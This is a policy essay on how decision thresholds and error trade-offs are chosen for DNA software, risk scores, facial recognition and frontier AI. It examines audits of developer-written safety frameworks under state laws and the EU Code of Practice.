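In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of the defence concerns the form in which they have to communicate their results. Forensic science raises the same issue, since whoever wrote New York's reporting rule or the Justice Department's verbal scale had to decide how much evidence was enough to count.

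### Putting a cost on each error

Suppose a laboratory compares many people with DNA samples, and a share p of them really are contributors. Let c_FP be the cost of wrongly including a non-contributor and c_FN the cost of missing a contributor. If FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, the average cost of a comparison is:

cost = c_FP × (1 − p) × FPR + c_FN × p × FNR

Here (1 − p) × FPR is the share of all comparisons that wrongly include someone, and p × FNR is the share that miss a contributor.

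The following example uses 500 contributors and 500 non-contributors, so p is 0.5. The lenient setting has the highest error rates from Maryland's tests, 1.3% and 16%, as if both came from a single test. The strict setting is invented, and represents the same software with a higher decision threshold. The figures are only illustrative:

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1.3% | 0.1% |
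| False negative rate | 16% | 30% |
| False inclusions | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Misses | 80 | 150 |
| Total cost, if a false inclusion is as bad as 1 miss | 86.5 | 150.5 |
| Total cost, if it is as bad as 10 misses | 145 | 155 |
| Total cost, if it is as bad as 20 misses | 210 | 160 |

The strict setting avoids six false inclusions but produces 70 more misses, so it is better only if one false inclusion is worse than 70/6, or about 11.7, misses. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Someone who used ten as the ratio would narrowly prefer the lenient setting, while a defence lawyer who thought 20 was more accurate would prefer the strict one, even if they agreed on every figure in the test report.

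The choice of setting also depends on whom the police send for comparison. If they test many people on weak suspicion, perhaps only 100 in 1,000 are contributors. The lenient setting then gives 11.7 false inclusions and 16 misses, while the strict setting gives 0.9 and 30, so the strict setting is better if a false inclusion counts as more than 1.3 misses. If 900 in 1,000 are contributors, the strict setting is better only if a false inclusion counts as more than 105 misses.

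The same arithmetic can produce a pass mark. Suppose that without the software the laboratory would include nobody and so miss all 500 contributors in the first example. The lenient setting finds 420 of them and wrongly includes 6.5 other people, so it is worth using only if a false inclusion is no worse than about 65 misses. For software that misses 16% of contributors, the pass mark, or highest acceptable false positive rate, is 84% divided by the number of misses considered as bad as one false inclusion. A prosecutor who puts that number at ten would set the pass mark at 8.4%, which the software would easily meet, while a defence lawyer who puts it at 100 would set the pass mark at 0.84%, which the software would fail to meet. Without the software, the laboratory would probably use older methods rather than include nobody, so both pass marks should be stricter.

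A laboratory weighing its own interests might choose yet another pass mark. A false inclusion discovered in court can damage its reputation, but a miss may never be discovered, because the police drop the suspect and the case goes unsolved.

Costs also determine how high the likelihood ratio should be before anyone acts on a single result. Let q be the probability that the person contributed, given the DNA result and everything else. Treating the person as a contributor has the lower expected cost when

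c_FP × (1 − q) < c_FN × q

or, rearranged, when the odds q/(1 − q) are greater than c_FP/c_FN. Those odds are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the prior odds, p/(1 − p). So an inclusion is worth acting on when

LR > (c_FP / c_FN) × (1 − p) / p

With a cost ratio of 10, the threshold is 10 if the prior odds are even and 100,000 if they are 1 to 10,000. New York's threshold of 1,000 would suit someone with a cost ratio of 10 and prior odds of 1 to 100, or someone with a cost ratio of 1,000 and even prior odds. The laboratory picked 1,000 from its test results, so the number isn't evidence of how the laboratory weighed the two errors.

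A cost ratio of ten means acting only when the odds are better than 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. This standard of proof is different from a ratio between numbers of errors, although many people believe that Blackstone's remark sets this standard for jurors, according to *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018). The lenient setting produces about 12 misses for every false inclusion when half the people are contributors, and about 1.4 when a tenth are, even though the laboratory's threshold is the same in both cases.

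The formula gives every false inclusion the same weight, although a ratio of 5,000 harms an innocent person more than a ratio of 2 does. It also adds up harms to different people, but someone might object to convicting an innocent person no matter how many other crimes the software helps to solve.

### What trade-offs people accept

Most Americans surveyed disagree with Blackstone that convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. In surveys of more than 12,000 people, 63% rated the two errors as equally harmful, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents gave this answer.

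These attitudes affect verdicts. *Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett, 2023) reports an experiment in which everyone saw the same evidence. Of the people who most wanted to avoid freeing the guilty, 58% voted to convict, compared with 25% of those who most wanted to avoid convicting the innocent. In a later study by the Wilson Center for Science and Justice, a defence lawyer in a fictional burglary trial reminded jurors of Blackstone's ratio, but this did not sway those already inclined to convict.

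Studies using other methods found different results. *Experimental Evidence of Type I and Type II Error Tradeoffs* (2025) summarises work by Stanton Hudja and colleagues, who gave students and members of the public a fixed number of points to spend on making either error less likely. Most people put preventing wrongful convictions first, though the experimenters never mentioned reasonable doubt. Bystranowski and Hannikainen (2023) ran three experiments with 2,492 people on laws that punish conduct associated with a crime, such as carrying burglary tools. Participants' attitudes depended mainly on how many innocent people the laws would convict, and much less on how many guilty people the laws would let off.

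The form of the question may explain part of the difference. People can avoid choosing when a survey offers "equally harmful" as an answer, but not when they have a fixed budget. Those who answer "equally harmful" may also overlook the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's point that when the crime was real, convicting the wrong person also leaves the guilty one free. By that reasoning, a wrongful conviction should usually be the worse error.

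Public opinion may also be changing. Uhl (2023) observes in *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person Go Free*, a study based on a representative German survey, that the public in many countries increasingly prioritizes punishing the guilty. A laboratory basing its cost ratio on public opinion would have to decide which question to ask and how often to repeat it. It would also have to adjust answers about convictions before applying them to DNA errors, because a DNA result that wrongly includes someone does not always lead to a conviction.

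Patients and medical professionals can differ on how many false alarms are acceptable, even when both want the patient to do well. For *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, researchers asked both groups how many they would accept from a bowel scan that found more cancers. The median professional would accept 1,250 extra false positives for each extra cancer found, and the median patient 4,250. These numbers are high partly because the experiment assumed that only 0.2% of people screened have cancer, so detecting another 10% of cancers would help only 20 people in 100,000. At least a quarter of the patients would have accepted more than the scale could record. For polyps, the figures were 6 for professionals and 22 for patients.

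If a hospital set the scan's threshold to suit its professionals, it would miss cancers that most patients would want it to find. The professionals might answer that they know better than patients what false alarms involve, or that someone has to pay for the follow-up tests.

Clinicians are sometimes no more willing than others to tolerate misses. *Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department*, a review, cites an estimate that trying to miss fewer than 2% of heart problems may do more harm than good because it leads to unnecessary investigations. It adds that clinicians may be uncomfortable with a 2% miss rate. In *Navigating the Complexity of Lung Cancer Surveillance Practices*, a small interview study, most providers wanted a prediction tool that erred towards false positives. Most also opposed giving patients the tool's results directly, because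 patients might misread the numbers or become anxious.

Some hospitals let the clinicians who will use a model choose its threshold. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme that shows the clinical team how many alerts each threshold would produce, what share of those alerts would be correct and what share of cases the model would catch. The team then weighs missed cases against the extra work of false alerts. This makes the trade-off explicit, but clinicians make it on patients' behalf.

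Researchers sometimes call a threshold "optimal" when it maximises the gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* tested a model at such a threshold and at two others. One kept the rate of missed infections below the physicians' own in every demographic group. The other was a probability of 42.3%, at which half of primary care clinicians would treat the patient. By the odds rule above, a clinician who treats at 42.3% counts unnecessary treatment as about three-quarters as bad as a missed infection. Maximising the gap gives the same threshold as minimising expected cost only when c_FP/c_FN equals the odds of infection, p/(1 − p). The "optimal" threshold therefore implies a cost ratio based on how common the infection is, rather than on how much harm anyone thinks each error does.

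How people weigh errors can also depend on how much a tool does by itself. *MULTI-CASE* (2024) reports that the few experts consulted about an investigation system wanted fewer misses from interactive tools but fewer false positives from automated ones, which surprised the system's developers. This makes sense if a person checks what an interactive tool finds but may not check an automated result. Police forces that choose their own thresholds for face-matching software also have to weigh misses against false positives.

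In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) provide the clearest comparison between affected people and everyone else. They asked 987 people in the US and 1,462 in the UK whether an AI program should decide welfare benefit claims if it was faster than public servants but wrongly rejected more people. For each week saved, respondents answering for themselves would accept, on average, an increase in false rejections of 2.4 percentage points in the US and 5 in the UK. But benefit claimants were less willing than other people to use the program, by about six points on a 100-point scale in both countries. Telling UK participants that claimants could appeal did not change their preferences.

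Dong and colleagues also asked some participants to predict the other group's answers. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the US and by 4.2 points in the UK, even though the UK participants earned money for accurate guesses. UK claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly. Non-claimants who knew a claimant or had claimed other benefits were not clearly more accurate. These gaps are modest, but claimants made up only a fifth of the US sample, so an agency that relied on the average answer would mostly be following non-claimants. It could not correct for this by asking non-claimants what claimants want.

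### When the parties choose different measures

A cost ratio can settle a disagreement only if the parties agree on what to measure. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica and the software company Northpointe disagreed about whether COMPAS was fair to Black defendants. COMPAS is Northpointe's program for predicting reoffending, and US courts used its scores in decisions about bail and sentencing.

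ProPublica's *Machine Bias* examined more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the COMPAS risk assessment tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the scores meant much the same for both groups. In ProPublica's data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value (PPV).

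Both were right about their own measure. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why the measures conflict. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend. The program correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group and wrongly flags (1 − p) × FPR. The PPV fixes the ratio between wrong and correct flags at (1 − PPV)/PPV, which gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

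If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but reoffend at different rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Take 1,000 people in each group, a PPV of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3:

| | Group with a 50% base rate | Group with a 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
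| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

In Broward County the base rates were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A developer could make the false positive rates equal, but only by giving up something else. Lowering the false positive rate of the first group in the table to 12.9% with the same PPV would mean missing 70% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 30% in the second group. Alternatively, the developer could use different thresholds for the two groups and let the PPV differ, but then the same label would mean a different level of risk depending on the defendant's group. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program makes no mistakes.

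Northpointe sold its program to courts, where a judge reading a score needs to know how often people with that score reoffend. A defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of being wrongly flagged. Auditors cannot require equality on all these measures when base rates differ, but the mathematics behind this limit gives no reason to prefer the judge's measure to the defendant's. The base rates are also disputable because the data record arrests and charges. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the data will exaggerate the difference in reoffending.

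The choice of measure also matters for DNA software. At the lenient setting, the false positive rate is 1.3%. If half of the people compared are contributors, 98.5% of inclusions are correct, but if only a tenth are, 87.8% are correct. A prosecutor who wants to know how often an inclusion is right therefore needs an estimate of how many of the people the police send are contributors. A laboratory cannot get that estimate from validation tests on DNA from known donors.

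## Audits against standards the developer wrote

When the parties disagree about measures and pass marks, an auditor can avoid the argument by taking the criteria from the developer. The developer publishes commitments about how it will test its system and what it will do if the tests go badly. The auditor compares the company's conduct with those commitments and reports that they match. Customers and the public seldom read the commitments or the audit report, but they hear that an independent auditor has approved the system, and many will conclude that it is safe.

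That conclusion may be wrong even if nobody has lied. If a bus company promises to check its brakes every five years and does so, an auditor can truthfully report that the company kept its promise. The report wouldn't establish whether five years is often enough, or whether the company could change the promise to ten years if the checks became expensive.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an "expectations gap" long known to accountants: the public believes that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors have a more modest job.

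### The privacy assessments of Facebook

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had deceived its users about privacy. The settlement required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor report on it every two years for 20 years. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor, argued in *Assessing the Federal Trade Commission's Privacy Assessments* (2016) that these reports were weaker than audits, though many people thought of them as audits. In an assessment, the client defines the basis for the evaluation, and an accountant certifies that the client has met it.

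Facebook's assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, concluded that the company's controls from February 2015 to February 2017 were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users through the maker of a personality quiz. Facebook had learned of this in December 2015, ten months into the period the assessment covered.

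In 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for violating the 2012 order. Hoofnagle had identified weaknesses in a standard that Facebook had helped to define, but the assessor had also failed to notice that Facebook was not meeting its obligations. The FTC's new order addressed both problems by requiring assessors to gather and test evidence themselves instead of relying mainly on managers' assertions, and by writing specific duties into the privacy programme, such as closer oversight of outside apps.

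### What California, New York and Illinois require

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, began writing safety frameworks voluntarily. A framework sets out which capabilities the company regards as dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Three US states now require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write one.

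California's SB 53 came first. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines the catastrophe as an incident in which a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer decides how capable a model must be before that risk calls for action. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

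An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. The same analysis lists their removal among the changes made to satisfy opponents, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) identifies an amendment signed this year as the final version. The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers the same ten topics as California's law but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them. If a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act gives individuals no right to sue.

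An earlier bill in the New York State Senate would have made developers state their requirements specifically enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. That would have ruled out criteria that no result could fail, like the DNA laboratories' "high" and "close". The final Act contains no such clause, and it also lacks the audits that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

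Illinois's SB 315 restored the audits. It is the first US law to require them of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and that the Illinois House passed it unanimously.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
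| Who sets the danger thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same topics | How it "approaches" the same topics |
| Required independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| How the developer can change the framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Same | Same |

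### What the Illinois audits will test

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls for an annual "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires the developer to have a framework, cover the ten topics in it and follow it. The auditor therefore has to check compliance with both the law and the developer's own document. The section does not require anyone to assess whether the thresholds in that document are low enough.

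Suppose two developers test how much their models help beginners complete a laboratory procedure needed to make a dangerous virus. One company's framework requires extra safeguards if the model raises the beginners' success rate by 10 percentage points, and the other's requires them at 40. Each model raises the rate by 25 points, and each company releases its model without the safeguards. An auditor who checked each company against its own framework would report a serious breach by the company with the 10-point threshold and none by the other, although the models gave beginners the same amount of help.

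A few parts of the Act could support a more searching audit. The report must include a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. An auditor could use this to criticise a company whose head of safety cannot delay a release. The section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance with it might have to ask whether a company's tests support its public claim that a model is low-risk. However, a company can defend a false statement that it made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Elsewhere, the Act refers to audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" when describing federal rules that could substitute for its own, which gives some support to a broader reading.

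None of this gives the auditor a standard for judging whether 40 points is too high. An auditor could say so anyway, since the Act lists what the report must include and does not forbid additions. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Although the Act bars each from having a financial interest in the other and bars payments that depend on the result, the developer can decline to rehire an auditor who offers unwelcome opinions.

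Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes "are actually operating as intended". This improves on self-reporting, since a company might publish a careful framework and ignore it. But the developer still decides what the processes are intended to achieve.

Outsiders will have some chance to judge for themselves, because the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger public safety. A company could have good reason to hide the details of a test involving a virus, but without them readers cannot tell whether the test's pass mark was sensible.

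### Acceptable risk in the EU Code of Practice

European rules call for more explanation from developers but leave the main decision to them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic" risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause.

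For each of these risks, a company that signs the code defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. The company explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, allows a safety margin and agrees not to go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. If tiers do not suit a risk, the company can define a different criterion.

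When a code requires companies to set measurable tiers and justify them, a model can fail and the regulator can question the justification. But two companies could sign the same code, justify different tiers and reach opposite decisions about equally capable models.

Which risks a standard covers matters as well as the level it sets. Brundage and colleagues compared company policies, the EU code and the California and New York laws on four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They judged that the EU code partially covers social harms and that the two state laws do not cover them at all. A developer could keep every promise those laws require while its chatbot encouraged a vulnerable user to self-harm, because one injury is far below the 50 needed for a catastrophe.

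### How OpenAI dropped a threshold

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk. One was persuasion, the danger that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale. The company rated models from "low" to "critical" and promised not to release any that still rated above "medium" in a category, including persuasion, after safeguards.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. It said the framework would now focus on risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

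These reasons are serious. Persuasion is hard to measure, and a threshold that nobody can measure does little good. A society can also sometimes recover from propaganda in a way that it could not from an engineered pandemic. Still, an auditor checking compliance would have examined persuasion in March 2025 but would not have needed to in May. OpenAI made the change itself, and the people whom a persuasive model might mislead had no say in it.

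In the same revision, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI could therefore lower its standard in response to competition, and it would judge for itself whether it had stayed within these limits.

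The three state laws allow revisions of this kind without anyone's permission, provided the developer publishes a justification within 30 days of the change. A developer could test a model, find that it exceeds a threshold, raise the threshold, release the model and publish its reasons a few weeks later. It would have to summarise its risk assessments by the time of release, which might reveal the change. But the new threshold would have the same weakness as New York's DNA threshold, because the developer, like the laboratory, would have chosen it after seeing the results.

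### Behaviour specifications as criteria

OpenAI moved persuasion to the rules in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should respond to people, including when to refuse a request and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Anthropic has published a similar document, which it calls a constitution. Both cover everyday conduct that the catastrophe frameworks leave out, so they come closer to what an ordinary user might expect of a chatbot.

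Developers' standards vary in how easily an auditor could use them. It is clear what would break a rule that a model must never help to create a biological weapon. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 contains a few absolute rules like this, but it mostly explains the company's reasoning and asks the model to use good judgement. That approach may produce better answers in unforeseen situations, but it also makes breaches harder to identify, because reasonable people can disagree about what good judgement would have been.

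In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested whether models follow developers' specifications. They split the specifications into more than 100 statements and used software to write prompts testing each one. They then gave the prompts to 16 models from six developers and used other models to judge whether the answers complied. They were particularly interested in whether a developer's model followed that developer's specification when the judge was also the developer's own model. They considered this a minimum that any company should meet, since the specification, the model and the judge are all its own. They still found gaps in compliance of up to 20%.

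This is useful evidence that a published specification does not describe exactly what a model does. The size of the gap is less certain, because a model used as a judge can misread a rule and may share blind spots with a model trained by the same company. A perfect score would show only that the developer had built the model it described. A user who found the model too cautious, or not cautious enough, would have a complaint about the specification itself, which the study was not designed to evaluate.

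### What auditors would need in order to judge adequacy

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would go beyond the developer's promises. They define an audit as verifying a company's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices "against relevant standards", which include regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's own policies. They say auditors should be free to define their own measures and criteria "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches".

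But as of December 2025, according to the paper, those outside standards for assessing frontier AI "remain nascent". Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts that differ from one company to the next, and the companies can influence what evaluators test, when they test it and what they publish. An auditor who thought a developer's threshold was too high would have no accepted, detailed criteria to cite, only expert opinion, which the developer's own experts could dispute.

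To show how far people can trust an audit, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Typical length | Example of a finding | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | In three weeks of testing, no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Differences between the company's documents and its practice |
| AAL-2 | Several months | The company followed its release procedure for this model | Problems in areas that the auditor did not sample |
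| AAL-3 | Several years | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The company obeyed agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It very roughly estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The two highest levels were not yet feasible when the paper was published. The paper counts a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, an independent evaluator, among the first audits at AAL-1.

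An Illinois audit would probably need to reach AAL-2 to be effective. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them, so they could easily miss that staff ignored the framework. PricewaterhouseCoopers' assessment of Facebook shows what can happen when auditors rely on what a company tells them.

However, assurance levels measure how confident an auditor is in a finding, not how strict the standard is. An AAL-4 audit could establish, almost beyond doubt, that a company had obeyed a rule too weak to protect anyone. An AAL-1 test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks might tell the public more about its safety. People who see only the level could mistake high assurance for a strict standard, so the audit report also needs to name the criterion and who wrote it.

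The paper suggests ways to develop outside standards, including a body to supervise auditors, with standards that the government would approve. Some of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain work if audits became common. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing the paper recommends. There is less reason to doubt its account of missing standards, which is unflattering to the field and matches the gaps in the state laws.

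### When a developer answers an outside standard

A standard that someone else wrote can still leave most of the content to the developer. Cybergenetics responded to ASB 018 paragraph by paragraph in its 2023 statement on TrueAllele, the rival to STRmix.

Cybergenetics begins its answers to five of the requirements with the same sentence, "These studies have been conducted." It then refers the reader to a table that matches more than 40 studies to a list of topics. The table names 21 studies that measured false inclusions and 15 that measured false exclusions, but it doesn't give the rates or any limit they had to stay below. Readers have to obtain the studies to find out how the software performed. ASB 018 permits this, as it does for the STRmix reports.

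The statement also covers the laboratories that use TrueAllele. Cybergenetics writes that each of them carries out its own internal validation, yet it describes the compliance set out in its document as applicable to all of them. The company adds that it is a consultant, not a crime laboratory, and that the requirements for crime laboratories therefore do not apply to it.

Cybergenetics's statement is good evidence that the company has done a great deal of testing. Eight of the studies appeared in peer-reviewed journals, some involved police laboratories, and the company offers to share them all on request. But the statement does not specify what result would have been unacceptable, and neither do the STRmix reports that the developer seems to have helped produce.

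### The case for letting developers write the standard

Developers know their systems best because they see a new model months before anyone else, know which tests it can cheat on, and employ many of the people who understand the risks. If a legislature wrote a test threshold into a statute, the next generation of models might make that test meaningless. Brundage and colleagues note that governments struggle to hire enough experts and to keep up with new designs, whereas a company can revise its framework quickly.

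A published promise is also easier to enforce than a vague duty to be careful. Before these laws, a developer that ignored its own framework risked mainly embarrassment. In New York it will risk a penalty, and the attorney general will have to prove only that the company broke its framework, not that the framework was wise. Customers and journalists can also compare companies' promises and ask why one is weaker than another.

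In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a state board with power to issue safety guidance and set auditing standards. According to the committee's analysis, the governor vetoed it, and the much narrower SB 53 followed. Supporters of the narrower approach can also make the political argument that a bill requiring developers to keep their own promises became law after the stronger one was vetoed.

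The main objection is that punishing companies for broken promises rewards those that promise less. In the virus test example, the company with the 10-point threshold faces a penalty and the company with the 40-point threshold does not. A lawyer advising either company would suggest a higher threshold, or wording that no result could contradict. Public comparison encourages lower thresholds, but only if outsiders can see and understand them. The penalties are too small to add much pressure in either direction, since $1 million is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that the New York law treats as large.

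Knowing a system well does not settle how much risk other people should bear. A developer may know better than anyone how likely its model is to help a terrorist. But the developer gains from releasing the model, while most of the people who might die in an attack do not, so they may want a stricter threshold. Expertise is a good reason for developers to propose the measures and run many of the tests, but a weaker reason for them to set the threshold alone.

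Speed is a better reason to let developers change their thresholds than to let them do so at any time. A law could let a developer revise its threshold for future models but hold it to the old one for any model it had already begun to test. The developer could still respond to new evidence, but a model that failed would still count as having failed unless someone outside the company agreed to an exception. Illinois could also ask its auditors for a separate opinion, with reasons, on whether each threshold was reasonable. Without accepted criteria, auditors would sometimes disagree, but readers could see separate findings on whether a developer had met its threshold and whether that threshold was reasonable.

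## Audits and tests shaped by what customers want

Customers are an obvious alternative to developers for setting the criteria an AI system should meet. They pay for the system, know what they bought it for, and can compare it with whatever they used before. Much of quality management takes its criteria from customers. ISO 9001, the international quality management standard for organisations of all kinds, requires them to identify their customers' requirements and monitor whether those customers are satisfied.

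Many forensic laboratories are accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the equivalent standard for testing laboratories. It applies the idea to validation by requiring the performance of a validated method to be "relevant to the customers' needs". For example, if a biscuit maker wants to check that a batch contains less than 10 parts per million of peanut, a method that detects peanut only above 100 parts per million would be useless, however consistent its results were.

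The standard also covers borderline results. If the laboratory measures 9 parts per million, give or take 2, the true figure could be over the limit. A laboratory that intends to declare a pass or fail must normally agree with the customer beforehand on how to treat that uncertainty.

The biscuit maker has its own reasons to want a careful test, since it would face a recall and perhaps a lawsuit if a bad batch passed and made people ill. Customers' expectations are a worse guide when the people harmed by errors cannot hold the customer responsible, as when a prosecutor orders a DNA test and a false positive would harm the defendant. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to be impartial and to resist commercial pressure. That should stop a laboratory from changing a result to please a customer, but the customer can still prefer a method that produces many false positives.

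### The threshold for police facial searches

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The software, made by Cognitec, scores how similar each photograph is to the picture and lists the best matches above a decision threshold. A trained operator then looks at the list and sends an investigating officer any match that seems right.

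The Home Office commissioned the UK's national measurement institute to test the software. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, together with about 180,000 real custody photographs divided equally among six groups by sex and ethnicity. In 3,513 searches the database also held a photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so any match was false:

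| Decision threshold | Right person found | False matches, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

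The last five columns show how often a search for someone not in the database still listed at least one person. At a threshold of 0.80, this happened in 9.9% of searches for Black women and 0.1% of searches for white women. The rate for Asian people was 4.0%, and people under 42 had higher rates than older people.

The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match puts people in the database at risk, since one of them could become a suspect. It does no direct harm to the person in the picture. Most people falsely matched belong to the same demographic group as the person in the picture. The laboratory also calculated who would appear if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked false matches, although they accounted for about 1% of arrests. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69%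 of arrests. The figures will differ for the real database, which does not hold equal numbers from each group.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) describes their response, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the change the following month. One document described the searches at the higher threshold as "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit".

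The forces were judging the software by how many leads it gave them, but the percentages reported from the documents don't separate correct leads from false ones. The laboratory's results allow a rough estimate. Suppose the higher threshold worked like 0.90 in the test, finding 92% of the people who were in the database and producing no false matches. Then the 14 leads in every 100 searches were all correct, and about 15 of the 100 searches were for someone in the database. At the lower threshold, only about 15 of the 56 leads could have been correct, and the other 41 would have been false. Raising the threshold would have lost the police about one correct lead in every 100 searches and spared them 41 false ones.

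That estimate probably makes the higher threshold look better than it is. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, while security camera images may be dark or blurred, which can lower the score of a correct match. If the higher threshold found only half of the people who were in the database, then about 28 in every 100 searches were for someone in the database, and raising the threshold lost about 14 correct leads and removed 28 wrong ones. A police force might reasonably object to that. Forces could find out which estimate is more accurate by checking how many of the lost leads had pointed to the right person.

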